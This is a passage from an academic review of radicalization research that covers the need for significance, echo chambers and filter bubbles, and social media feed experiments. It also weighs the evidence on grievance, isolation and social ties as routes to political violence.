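The need for significance has the same problem. Kruglanski and colleagues say that it includes the needs for competence and belonging, and they count autonomy as another means of gaining significance. Ellenberg finds the need for significance in every rival theory of radicalization he reviews. He interprets fear of death as fear of being forgotten, and uncertainty about oneself as a threat to one's worth. He also treats perceived injustice, love, adventure and the wish to help others as sources or expressions of the same motive. His idea of a network is just as broad, because it includes imaginary ones. He counts the great thinkers and environmentalists of history as the network of Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

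One objection is that the need for significance is too broad to predict who will become violent. If humiliation, the fear of humiliation and the prospect of glory can all arouse it, nearly every adult has felt it, yet almost no one becomes violent. After an attack, an investigator can always find one of the three in the attacker's past.

Kruglanski and colleagues consider the breadth a strength because it shows what many separate lines of research have in common. They also never claimed that the need alone leads to violence. Suppose that in a population of 1 million, 100,000 people have an aroused need for significance, 1,000 belong to networks that praise violence, and 100 are in both groups. Suppose 5 of those 100 carry out an attack and nobody else does. Every attacker then had the need, but only 1 in 20,000 people with the need attacked, and the correlation between having the need and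 attacking is about 0.007 across the population. Within those networks, however, the 100 members with the need have a 1 in 20 risk of attacking, while the other 900 have none.

The 3N model predicts a strong effect only when its three factors combine, so the weak average correlations in the meta-analyses do not refute it, and the positive correlations in Da Silva and colleagues' work do not confirm it. The four surveys by Jasko and colleagues come closer to a proper test. The prediction held in three of them for the need to matter as a group, but mostly failed for the need to matter as an individual. The experiments on frustration and volunteering also tested predictions that could have turned out wrong.

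To predict more, the theory would need a way to determine in advance how large a loss or gain is. Kruglanski and colleagues propose that the size depends on how far a person falls short of a value, how highly the group ranks that value, how united the group is and how long the loss will last. They acknowledge that these quantitative claims have not yet been tested.

Waterschoot and Roets (2025) found the need for significance difficult to measure directly, so they divided it in a survey into autonomy, competence and relatedness, which is the need for close connections with other people. Frustrated relatedness was a prominent predictor of extremist attitudes, partly because it was associated with aggression, while the other two added little. This fits laboratory experiments in which exclusion makes people more open to extreme groups. It fits less well with the American offenders, among whom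 failure at work predicted violence separately from rejection. Calling both "loss of significance" leaves it unclear whether a lonely person with a good job is at greater risk than an unemployed person with close friends.

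## Echo chambers: closed information environments make views more extreme

In the 3N model, members of a network make violence attractive by respecting the people who commit it. Echo chamber theories focus instead on how people learn from their network which sources to believe and which to dismiss. The idea is popular, but a literature review for the Royal Society notes that even academic researchers do not always agree on exact definitions of "echo chamber" and "filter bubble".

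### Missing voices and distrusted voices

People tend to choose sources that agree with them, which researchers call selective exposure. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that nonpolitical features of partisan channels can also attract viewers who do not fully share the channel's slant and who then form a habit of watching.

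Software can narrow the supply further. If an algorithm ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, someone who clicks on left-wing posts will see more of them and have more to click on. Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" for the effect of this personalized selection on the information people see. Users rarely know how the selection works, so they have trouble taking it into account.

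In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) defines an "epistemic bubble" as any network that leaves out relevant voices, whether through software, censorship or a person's choice of friends. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics would hear about every new opera but might miss that the country was sliding into fascism, because their friends, though reliable, leave out important political news.

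In a bubble, agreement can be weak evidence even when people formed their opinions independently. If someone who believes in the paleo diet trusts only fellow believers about food, those believers' agreement is very weak evidence for the diet, because the choice of whom to trust guaranteed it.

Nguyen, by contrast, defines an echo chamber as a community that trusts its own members far more than outsiders, and whose members must hold beliefs that justify this difference in trust. The definition draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of conservative American media. They found that the radio host Rush Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media, gave familiar words private meanings, and explained opposing views in ways that also discredited the people who held them. Nguyen compares this to the way cults, in traditional accounts, isolate recruits by teaching them to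 distrust everyone else.

### Why exposure should cure one and not the other

Suppose Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that a vaccine is dangerous, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then hears a doctor say it is safe. How much she should change her estimate depends on what she believes about doctors. Like the jurors in the earlier example, she multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio, which the table gives for three possible beliefs about doctors.

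| What Dana believes about doctors | Chance they say "safe" if it is dangerous | Chance they say "safe" if it is safe | Ratio | Dana's new estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are usually right | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 50% |
| They repeat what drug companies want | 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% |
| They work hardest to hide real dangers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |

If Dana has been in a bubble, she has not met a doctor who disagreed, and one conversation with such a doctor lowers her confidence from 80% to 50%. If she has been in an echo chamber, the same conversation leaves her confidence unchanged or raises it. Nguyen calls the process that raises it a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. It can also strengthen Dana's trust in her own side. If a friend had warned her that doctors would say this, the friend's prediction was correct, which gives Dana some reason to believe the friend next time.

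Dana's arithmetic is correct in all three rows. Nguyen argues that members of an echo chamber may care about the truth and reason well, but from bad assumptions about whom to trust. This is Nguyen's answer to people who say that voters in a "post-truth" era no longer care about facts. Everyone depends on assumptions about whom to trust, since almost nobody can check climate data alone. Wide distrust is sometimes justified, as it would have been for an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise.

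Nguyen's main example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a child sex trafficking ring connected to Hillary Clinton operated out of a Washington pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of an online forum that promoted the theory, forced his way into the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the forum decided that Welch was a paid actor and took this as confirmation of the conspiracy.

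The distinction between bubbles and echo chambers could be circular. If contrary evidence changes people's minds, a defender can say they were in a bubble, and if it doesn't, that they were in an echo chamber. To test the distinction, researchers would have to measure how much people trust outsiders before exposing them to outside views. The main experiments have mostly varied only what people hear. Nguyen similarly objects that studies showing liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

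### Adding and removing opposing voices

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 1,652 Democrats and Republicans, recruited by a survey firm, who used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. Participants did not know in advance what it would post.

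Neither Republicans nor Democrats became more moderate on average. Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points in a conservative direction on a seven-point scale, and Democrats moved a statistically insignificant 0.02 points in a liberal direction. Bail and colleagues also estimate a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for Republicans who could answer every question about the posts. But only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group could do this, and the estimate assumes that the offer changed nobody else's views. The larger figure therefore comes mostly from attributing the whole average effect to 17% of the group (0.12 / 0.17 ≈ 0.7).

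The Republican result fits Nguyen's account of echo chambers, but Bail and colleagues did not establish why it happened. Participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from prominent partisans, who are more extreme than ordinary voters.

People may react differently to opponents they can talk to. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, randomly assigned Labour and Conservative supporters in England to discuss a government plan on asylum and immigration either with their own side or in a mixed group. The 724 participants met on Zoom, and most talked for half an hour in groups of six to eight. A facilitator was present but set few rules.

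Before the discussions, Conservatives averaged 7.8 and Labour supporters 2.2 on a ten-point scale of support for the plan. Like-minded discussion widened this gap by well over one point compared with mixed discussion. It also increased affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party and warmth toward one's own. Hobolt and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate both parties from 0 to 100 and subtracting one rating from the other. People in like-minded groups were about 5 points more polarized than those in mixed groups, although the effect was reliable only among Labour supporters.

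Like-minded groups became about 2 points more polarized, while mixed groups became about 3.2 points less polarized. Roughly 60% of the difference therefore came from mixed groups becoming friendlier to the other side, so the experiment is better evidence that mixed company reduces polarization than that like-minded company increases it. In a separate survey, Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative scored over 20 points higher on polarization than those with evenly mixed friends. The experiment's half-hour discussions with strangers account for at most a quarter of that gap. The rest could come from years of such conversations, or from hostile partisans choosing like-minded friends.

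Hobolt and colleagues call their like-minded groups echo chambers, but in Nguyen's terms they were temporary bubbles, because nobody taught the participants to distrust the other side. The exercise resembles the older laboratory experiments on group discussion.

Much larger changes in what people saw on Facebook had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American adults saw. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, but that was roughly 48 million of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States.

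The team then ran an experiment on 23,377 consenting users from late September to late December 2020, spanning the presidential election. For half of them, Facebook ranked content from like-minded sources lower in the feed. That content fell to 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half. Posts from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and neutral sources made up the rest of the difference. The researchers measured eight kinds of attitude, including hostility between parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by Cohen's convention. Meta employees worked on the study, but the academics controlled the analysis and took no money from the company.

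Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the null result. One is that most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. The typical participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day in the treatment group and 143 in the control group, a difference of 51. If about 7% of those 51 posts were political, which is the share for the median user, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. Another reason is that the experiment only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it seemed unethical. Adding such content could do more harm than removing it does good.

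### Changing what the algorithm selects

Critics claim that recommendation algorithms create filter bubbles and lead people down "rabbit holes", in which the content comes from the user's own side and becomes more extreme over time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both claims with 8,883 people on a website that imitated YouTube.

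In three of the four experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations taken from YouTube's real network. For some people, three of the four shared the slant of the last video, and for others the recommendations were evenly split. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at one level. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports an average viewing time of only 23 minutes.

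The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had minimal effects on political attitudes. The choice of the first video did affect moderates' attitudes, so the method could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects from long-term exposure or effects on small groups of susceptible people.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that the hostility of posts may matter more than which side they come from. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan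 violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of an average feed.

After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, each with its own control group. A week later, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American party hostility. Both effects were barely statistically significant. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but these differences were gone by the final survey.

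An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because experiments that change only the ideological balance of a feed often have little effect. The expert also cautions that the study ran during the most heated stage of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

The Facebook experiment may also have failed to change attitudes because removing an influence does not undo what it has already done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this on 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in 2023. X then let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed selected by an algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them to use it, so some switched the algorithm on, others switched it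 off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who did not.

| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
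| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right column are. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following such accounts. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes the asymmetry to this. However, the people who switched it on came from the quarter of users who had preferred the simpler feed, and they may have differed from other users in other ways.

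These results support the idea that algorithms affect opinion, but they don't quite fit a filter bubble. A bubble built from each user's own preferences should make users on both the left and the right more extreme. Here the average opinion moved in one direction, and neither party loyalty nor hostility between parties changed measurably.

### Who watches extremist content

None of these experiments measured support for political violence, and probably few of their participants were extremists. Research on extremist content has mostly tracked what people watch.

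In an influential study summarized by Liu and colleagues, Manoel Ribeiro's team analysed 349 YouTube channels and nearly 6 million people who commented on them. People who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment later on channels of the "alt-right", a movement that includes white nationalists. This fits a gradual path toward extremism, but comment data can't show how much was due to the algorithm and how much to the viewers' own taste. Ribeiro later co-wrote a 2024 paper whose findings favoured taste as the explanation. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes him as saying that someone who followed recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than users typically do.

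Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined a national survey with browser software that recorded what people watched. As Liu and colleagues describe the results, few people watched extremist or milder "alternative" channels, and watching them was associated with hostile attitudes toward women. Viewers also tended to subscribe to the channels, so they had sought the content out at some point, though YouTube's algorithm may have introduced some of them to it. In *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes the researchers' warning that "even low levels of algorithmic amplification can have damaging consequences" across so many users.

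The criminologists Michael Wolfowicz, David Weisburd and Badi Hasisi came closer to testing radicalization of opinion. They suppressed Twitter's personalization for a randomly chosen group of new users and asked participants whether suicide bombings could be justified. The relation between the structure of people's networks and their answers depended on whether personalization was on, which suggests that closed networks and automated selection may matter in combination. But participants chose their own contacts, so only the personalization was random. Combined effects are also hard to establish, because detecting one takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

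### How an average can hide the people who matter

Political violence is so rare that an influence could cause most of it without affecting most people. If like-minded content made 1% of Facebook's American users, more than 2 million people, half a standard deviation more extreme and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by 0.005 standard deviations, far less than the Facebook experiment could detect.

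Nyhan and colleagues looked for effects within subgroups defined by characteristics such as ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and earlier exposure to like-minded content. None of the 272 estimates was statistically significant. This is good evidence against large effects on, for example, strong conservatives in general, but it is weak evidence about people who already sympathize with violence or distrust all outside sources, because the study did not identify them.

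A bigger sample of the general public is an inefficient way to find such people. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations needs about 16 / d² people in each group. The requirements for the example above are:

- 16 / 0.005² = 640,000 people per group, if researchers sample the general public
- 16 / 0.1² = 1,600 per group, if they recruit from a population in which 1 person in 5 is vulnerable
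- 16 / 0.5² = 64 per group, if everyone they recruit is vulnerable

In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that practical constraints limit the effects academic experiments can detect. Recruiting the right participants would help more than recruiting a larger sample.

A better experiment would therefore start with people who already watch extremist channels or score high on distrust of outside sources. It would run for months and reduce exposure to extremist content for a randomly chosen group, since increasing it would be unethical. Researchers would measure trust in outsiders beforehand, to test Nguyen's prediction that exposure to other views works only on people who still trust outsiders to some degree. They would also measure readiness for illegal or violent action, perhaps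 with Moskalenko and McCauley's radicalism scale, and compare both the average scores and how many people in each group reach the extreme end.

This design also misses how people first become involved. People who already watch extremist channels may have changed before the study begins, and if X is any guide, reducing their exposure might not reverse the change. To study that first stage, researchers would have to recruit people before they found such channels, when little distinguishes them from everyone else.

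## How much do grievance and isolation explain?

Researchers who ask what sets future extremists apart usually begin with grievance and isolation from other people. A grievance is a felt injustice done to a person or their group. Nearly every account of radicalization includes both grievance and isolation, but theorists disagree about how much each explains.

Moghaddam's staircase model starts with unfairness, and McCauley and Moskalenko treat most of their mechanisms as reactions to harm or threat. Kruglanski sees injustice as only one of several things that arouse the need to matter. Sageman's early research on jihadist networks supports the view that millions of people share the grievance and that their friends and relatives mostly determine which of them act.

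If grievances drive radicalization, two people with the same grievance should face a similar risk whoever their friends are. If social ties drive it, their risks should depend heavily on who their friends are, and a person with radical friends might become involved without a strong grievance.

### Which risk factors matter most

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (2021), by Wolfowicz, Yael Litmanovitz, Weisburd and Hasisi, pooled 1,302 effect sizes from 127 studies in 20 countries, mostly wealthy democracies. It separated support for political violence (attitudes), willingness to take part in it (intentions) and actual involvement (behaviour). The table gives the average correlation of each outcome with some factors related to grievance and isolation, and with a few others for comparison. A dash means the review has no estimate.

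| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that one's group is deprived | 0.16 | 0.36 | – |
| Feeling personally deprived | 0.11 | 0.14 (not significant) | – |
| Feeling unjustly treated | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Weak attachment to the surrounding society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Few social contacts | 0.16 | – | – |
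| Friends involved in crime or radicalism | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |

Grievance correlates only weakly with radical attitudes, at 0.16, corresponding to less than 3% of the variation. Group deprivation correlates much more strongly with intentions, at 0.36, or about 13%. The review has no estimate of how either kind of deprivation relates to behaviour, so the claim that deprived people go on to commit violence rests largely on what people say they support or would do.

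The weakest factors were mostly facts about a person's background. Being an immigrant (0.01), being a student (0.00) and having depression (0.00) were unrelated to radical attitudes, and a religious upbringing was unrelated to radical behaviour (0.01). The strongest protective factor for attitudes was a sense of duty to obey the law (−0.55). The strongest risk factors for intentions were identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group (0.52), and obsessive passion, a commitment to a cause that a person can no longer control (0.50). The strongest risk factor for behaviour was an earlier prison sentence (0.63), although that figure comes from only two samples.

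Some of these large correlations explain less than they appear to. A person who feels one with a cause and cannot stop thinking about it may already be radical in most respects, so the factor partly describes the outcome. The attitude and behaviour columns are also not directly comparable. The attitude figures come mainly from surveys of ordinary people, while many of the behaviour figures come from studies that deliberately selected offenders and compared them with others, which makes the correlations larger.

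The review also examined each factor separately, so two overlapping factors could both get credit for the same variation. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, analyzed the twelve strongest correlates of radical intentions together. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries about their willingness to use violence for a party or religion they supported. Moral neutralization (justifying violence to oneself), obsessive passion and perceived discrimination each remained clearly related to these intentions after accounting for the other factors. Anger, identity fusion and group deprivation added much less once the model included these three.

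One form of grievance, discrimination, therefore still predicted intentions when tested alongside other factors. Its slope was the smallest of the three, at 0.24, against 0.42 for moral neutralization and 0.29 for obsessive passion. The relation also held only among people within a country, since countries where people reported more discrimination did not have higher average intentions. But the survey was poorly suited to studying grievance, because 29 of its 41 samples consisted of supporters of a political party, usually the one in government, and people who suffer discrimination for backing the ruling party do not represent an excluded minority well.

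Bélanger and colleagues also questioned 80 imprisoned jihadists in Spain. Moral neutralization and obsessive passion were again strongly related to radical intentions, but perceived discrimination was only weakly related, and that relation might be zero (0.16, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.32). Grievance may bring people into a movement without determining how violent they become once inside. A simpler possibility is that nearly all the prisoners felt aggrieved, so grievance could explain little of the difference between them.

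Comparing extremists with one another raises the same problem. *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States* (LaFree, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) compared violent and non-violent extremists in a database of 1,473 people. The violent ones more often had unstable work, radical friends, a history of mental illness and a criminal record. The two groups did not differ in education, marriage or having radical relatives. These results agree with Jasko's earlier study of American offenders partly because both studies used the same database, so they do not independently confirm each other.

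Comparing violent with non-violent extremists can miss a factor that matters a great deal. Suppose 100,000 people in a population of 1 million feel aggrieved, and grievance doubles the chance of becoming an extremist from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. There are then 200 aggrieved extremists and 900 others. If 1 extremist in 10 turns violent regardless of grievance, 20 of the aggrieved extremists and 90 of the others will. Aggrieved people make up 18% of both the violent extremists (20 of 110) and the non-violent ones (180 of 990), so the comparison shows no difference. But an aggrieved person is still twice as likely as anyone else to become a violent extremist (20 per 100,000 against 10).

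### Wrongs to oneself and wrongs to one's group

A woman whose employer pays her less than a colleague has a personal grievance. If she thinks employers underpay women in general, she has a group grievance, whatever her own salary. This distinction helps explain why research on relative deprivation looked inconclusive for a long time.

Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, argue that many researchers who claimed to study relative deprivation had not measured it. They screened more than 860 studies and kept 210, with 186,073 participants. They rejected about 300 because the researchers had inferred deprivation from incomes, schooling or national statistics without asking people whether they felt deprived.

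Across the tests that remained, the average correlation between deprivation and its supposed consequences was 0.13. It rose to 0.17 when the questions covered resentment or unfairness as well as the size of the gap, and to 0.20 when the type of deprivation also matched the type of consequence, so that personal deprivation was used to predict outcomes like theft or drug use and group deprivation to predict outcomes like protest. When the questionnaires were also reliable, it reached 0.23. That is still a modest correlation, but it explains about three times as much variation as the overall average.

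Group deprivation is therefore the kind to look for in political violence. Like the American airmen's frustration over promotion, it need not match people's actual circumstances. One study cited in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* found that 90% of a sample of Palestinian terrorists had been in full-time work, compared with 60% of the general population. Jonas Kunst and Milan Obaidi argued in a 2020 review that feeling unjustly worse off explains violent extremism better than poverty does. Obaidi's own surveys found that Muslims born in Western countries felt more deprived as a group than Muslims who had moved there, and that this feeling was associated with more support for extremism. Those born in the West probably felt more deprived because they compare themselves with the majority, while immigrants also compare their lives with the ones they left.

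The meta-analysis supports the link to protest better than the link to violence. Its category of "collective behaviour" combined all kinds of collective action with approval of political violence, so a correlation with that category could come entirely from people who protested peacefully. Measures that included resentment (0.14) predicted collective behaviour no better than measures that left it out (0.15), which fits poorly with the idea that anger turns deprivation into action.

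Surveys also don't show whether the grievance came first. Protesters may learn on the march that their group is badly treated, and an ex-prisoner may feel deprived because a conviction closed off jobs. Smith and colleagues found that the 32 tests from longitudinal studies, which question the same people more than once, gave about the same average result as the 691 tests from single surveys. That is mildly reassuring, but a stable grievance and a stable opinion will correlate over time even if neither affects the other. The longitudinal studies of radicalization that Wolfowicz's team pooled were also limited because they questioned people at short intervals and recorded little change.

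Amy Nivette, Manuel Eisner and Denis Ribeaud (2017) followed teenagers in Zurich from age 15 to 17. After they allowed for other influences, being upset about conflict and repression affecting a group did not generally predict more extremist attitudes later. It did predict them among teenagers who already made excuses for breaking rules and using violence. Making such excuses, known as moral neutralization, was the strongest factor in the 40-country survey.

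Only experiments provide firm evidence that grievance causes anything. In one, Peter Grant had groups of women write an opinion paper, then told them that male judges, who did not exist, had rejected it for sexist reasons. Smith and colleagues left such experiments out of their main analysis, but found an average correlation of 0.21 between induced deprivation and later attitudes and behaviour across 32 such tests. Unfair treatment can therefore change what people think and do soon afterwards, but these experiments come nowhere near showing that it makes them violent. Researchers cannot ethically impose a lasting injustice on people to find out, although Hall and Nguyen could impose bad working conditions on AI agents.

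### Three things that "isolation" can mean

Writers on radicalization use "isolation" for at least three situations: a person is lonely before meeting any extremists, a recruit drops old friends after joining, or the outside world cuts off a whole group. People in these situations may give opposite answers to a survey question about loneliness, because a lonely student may have nobody to talk to, while a member of an underground cell has intense friendships inside it and talks to nobody else.

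Loneliness before joining has the best experimental support. The standard method is Cyberball, an online game in which a participant tosses a ball with two or more players whom the computer secretly controls. After a few throws, the others stop passing the ball to the participant. Being ignored for a few minutes reliably hurts. Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams (2018) found that ignored participants were afterwards more open to extreme groups than participants who had received their share of throws. In two other experiments cited by Wolfowicz's team, exclusion made people more willing to join a radical group and to act violently on its behalf.

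Emma Renström, Hanna Bäck and Holly Knapton (2020) found that exclusion made people more receptive to radical groups mainly if they were unusually sensitive to rejection. Clara Pretus and colleagues (2018) tested a more at-risk group, 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Barcelona whom a survey had identified as sympathetic to jihadist ideas. The men held some values sacred, meaning they would not trade them for any material benefit. After being excluded in the ball game, they became more willing to fight and die for values they had not held sacred before.

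Wood and Hales note that excluded people try to improve their chances of acceptance by copying a group's behaviour and complying with its requests. That explains why an extreme group might attract them, but the same tendency would also make a choir or a football club more attractive. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose which group to offer, so the results show that exclusion makes people easier to recruit, but not whether they prefer extremists when they have a choice.

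Research outside the laboratory is consistent with the experiments but less conclusive. *Regaining power* surveyed people who opposed the rules against COVID-19 and found that those who felt more excluded were more willing to fight the rules illegally and violently, partly because they wanted to regain a sense of control. *The abortion divide* found that people in the minority were more willing than people in the majority to take part in radical actions, but did not approve of such actions more. If the finding holds up elsewhere, exclusion may affect action without first changing opinion.

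Extreme views may also cause the exclusion that people report in such surveys. For example, someone who rants about vaccines at every dinner will get fewer invitations. The ball game rules this out because chance decides who is left out, but it lasts a few minutes and the participants know they can go home. Real loneliness may last for years, and nobody has tested whether longer exposure makes its effects larger or people adapt and the effects shrink.

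Cutting ties after joining is a different process, in which isolation results from radicalization and may then deepen it. Moghaddam places this process on the third floor of the staircase. The jihadists in Jasko's second Indonesian survey, who felt distant from friends, family and nation, may be an example. In the risk-factor review, people whose friends mostly shared their background held more radical attitudes (0.31), and people with friends in other groups held slightly less radical ones (−0.09). But neither figure shows whether people dropped their other friends because of the movement or never had any.

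The difference matters for prevention. A lonely teenager may need new company before an extremist group offers it. Someone who has already joined one may have plenty of company, and it would help more if old friends and relatives stayed in touch despite the person's opinions.

The third kind of isolation is that of the group as a whole, which is the kind McCauley and Moskalenko include in their list of mechanisms. Almost none of the quantitative evidence bears on it, because the risk-factor review covers only characteristics of individuals. The closest figures measure perceived threat rather than isolation. The belief that a powerful enemy endangers one's group correlates at 0.35 with radical attitudes and 0.26 with radical intentions. The main evidence for the mechanism comes from histories of groups such as the Red Army Faction, which are hard to interpret because governments usually drive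 a group underground after it has begun to use violence.

### Lone attackers and their contacts

Isolation does not explain all lone attacks, even though these seem to be the best evidence that it leads to violence. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) coded biographical details of 119 people in the United States and Europe who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone. They found no common profile. Many of the attackers were socially isolated, but many were not. In 64% of the cases, the attacker had told relatives or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism, and in 79% other people knew of the attacker's extremist beliefs. Attackers also regularly dealt with a wider movement or organization.

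"Lone" therefore describes these people's attacks more accurately than their lives. The figures don't fit a simple account in which a person with no human contact turns violent. Someone who lives alone but tells a brother about a bombing plan is isolated in one sense but not in another. Because the study had no comparison group, the share of attackers who were isolated cannot by itself show that isolation raised their risk.

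### Friends, relatives and the chance to join

Attackers who belonged to organizations had usually joined through people they knew. Sageman found that about two thirds of the jihadists for whom he had information had been friends with other members before they joined. Donatella della Porta, a sociologist who studied Italian left-wing militants of the 1970s, found that 843 of 1,214 already had at least one friend in the organization, and nearly 300 had a relative in it.

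Radical friends and radical relatives seem to influence people somewhat differently. In the risk-factor review, having deviant or radical friends correlated with radical behaviour at 0.30, and having radical relatives at 0.18. *Is radicalization a family issue*, a systematic review, also found more radicalization among people with extremist relatives and less among those committed to their families. But among the American extremists studied by LaFree and colleagues, violence was associated with having radical friends and not with having radical relatives. One possible explanation is that relatives pass on a cause, while people more often commit crimes with friends. The American study may also have included too few extremists with radical relatives to detect a difference.

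Della Porta's and Sageman's figures alone cannot measure the effect of friendship. To estimate how much a radical friend raises the risk, a researcher would need to know how many people had such a friend but did not join. People also choose their friends, often because they already agree with them.

Random assignment addresses the problem that people choose their own friends, at least for mild outcomes. In an experiment by Emma Thomas and colleagues, cited in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, contact with peers influenced whether participants chose radical or non-radical solutions to a political problem. Peers moved participants toward radical solutions only if the participants already thought radical action could be legitimate. The effect of peers thus depended on an existing disposition, much as the effect of grievance did among the Zurich teenagers.

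Social ties also affect who can join, because secret organizations prefer recruits whom their members already know. Two people with identical views may therefore have very different chances of joining if only one of them went to school with a member. On this account, grievance helps explain why an organization has sympathizers in one country or decade and not in another, while ties help explain which sympathizers it takes in.

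This division of labour is plausible, but the evidence for each half differs. The evidence for ties comes from data on real offenders, without random assignment, while the evidence for grievance includes randomized experiments but almost no data on violence. Comparing the two sets of correlations would not show which factor matters more, because they cover different outcomes in different kinds of people.

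### Studies that could decide

A direct test would measure grievance, loneliness and friendships before anyone had radicalized, then wait. The difficulty is numbers. Even if 1 person in 100,000 committed political violence each year, a survey that followed 10,000 people for ten years would expect to include one offender:

10,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 1

A national register covering 5 million people over the same period would include about 500 offenders. Nordic governments keep registers that record jobs, schools, family relations and convictions year by year. Researchers could match each offender with several non-offenders of the same age, sex and district, and compare their records from before the first offence. This could show whether a job loss or a radical classmate came first. The registers don't record feelings, so researchers studying them would have to rely on the minority of people who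 had also answered questions about fairness and loneliness in an earlier survey.

An experiment could separate the theories more cheaply, though only for milder outcomes. Researchers would randomly vary whether participants' group is treated unfairly, whether other players exclude the participant, and whether a radical or a moderate group then welcomes them. They would record whether participants make a sacrifice for the group, such as giving up part of their payment to support it.

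If radicalization starts with injustice, unfair treatment should increase support for the radical group whether or not the participant has been excluded. If it depends mainly on social ties, being welcomed should matter most, and people should support whichever group welcomes them. Kruglanski's theory implies that unfair treatment and exclusion can each have the same effect, because both lower a person's sense of mattering. Either one should make people more eager to join whichever group offers respect, radical or moderate.

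To learn whether loneliness contributes to radicalization over months, researchers could offer mentoring and ordinary social activities to a random half of a large group of isolated teenagers. The clubs would have to include a mix of teenagers, since Dishion's programmes increased problem behaviour by bringing delinquent teenagers together. If the mentored half grew less lonely but were just as likely as the other half to come to approve of political violence, loneliness would more likely be a correlate of radicalization than a cause.

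## Does radicalization proceed by steps, and does belief lead to action?

People who call radicalization a step-by-step process may mean that change is gradual, that the steps come in a fixed order (as in Moghaddam's staircase model), or that belief comes before action. Each can be true without the others. For example, a man might carry packages for an armed group as a favour to his cousin, later hide weapons for it, and only then read its pamphlets and adopt its beliefs. His change would be gradual, but his actions would have come before his beliefs.

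### How small acts lead to larger ones

In McCauley and Moskalenko's slippery slope, delivering a message can make someone readier to deliver a bomb. The usual explanation is self-justification. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their actions conflict with their beliefs. They can't undo the act, so they often change the belief.

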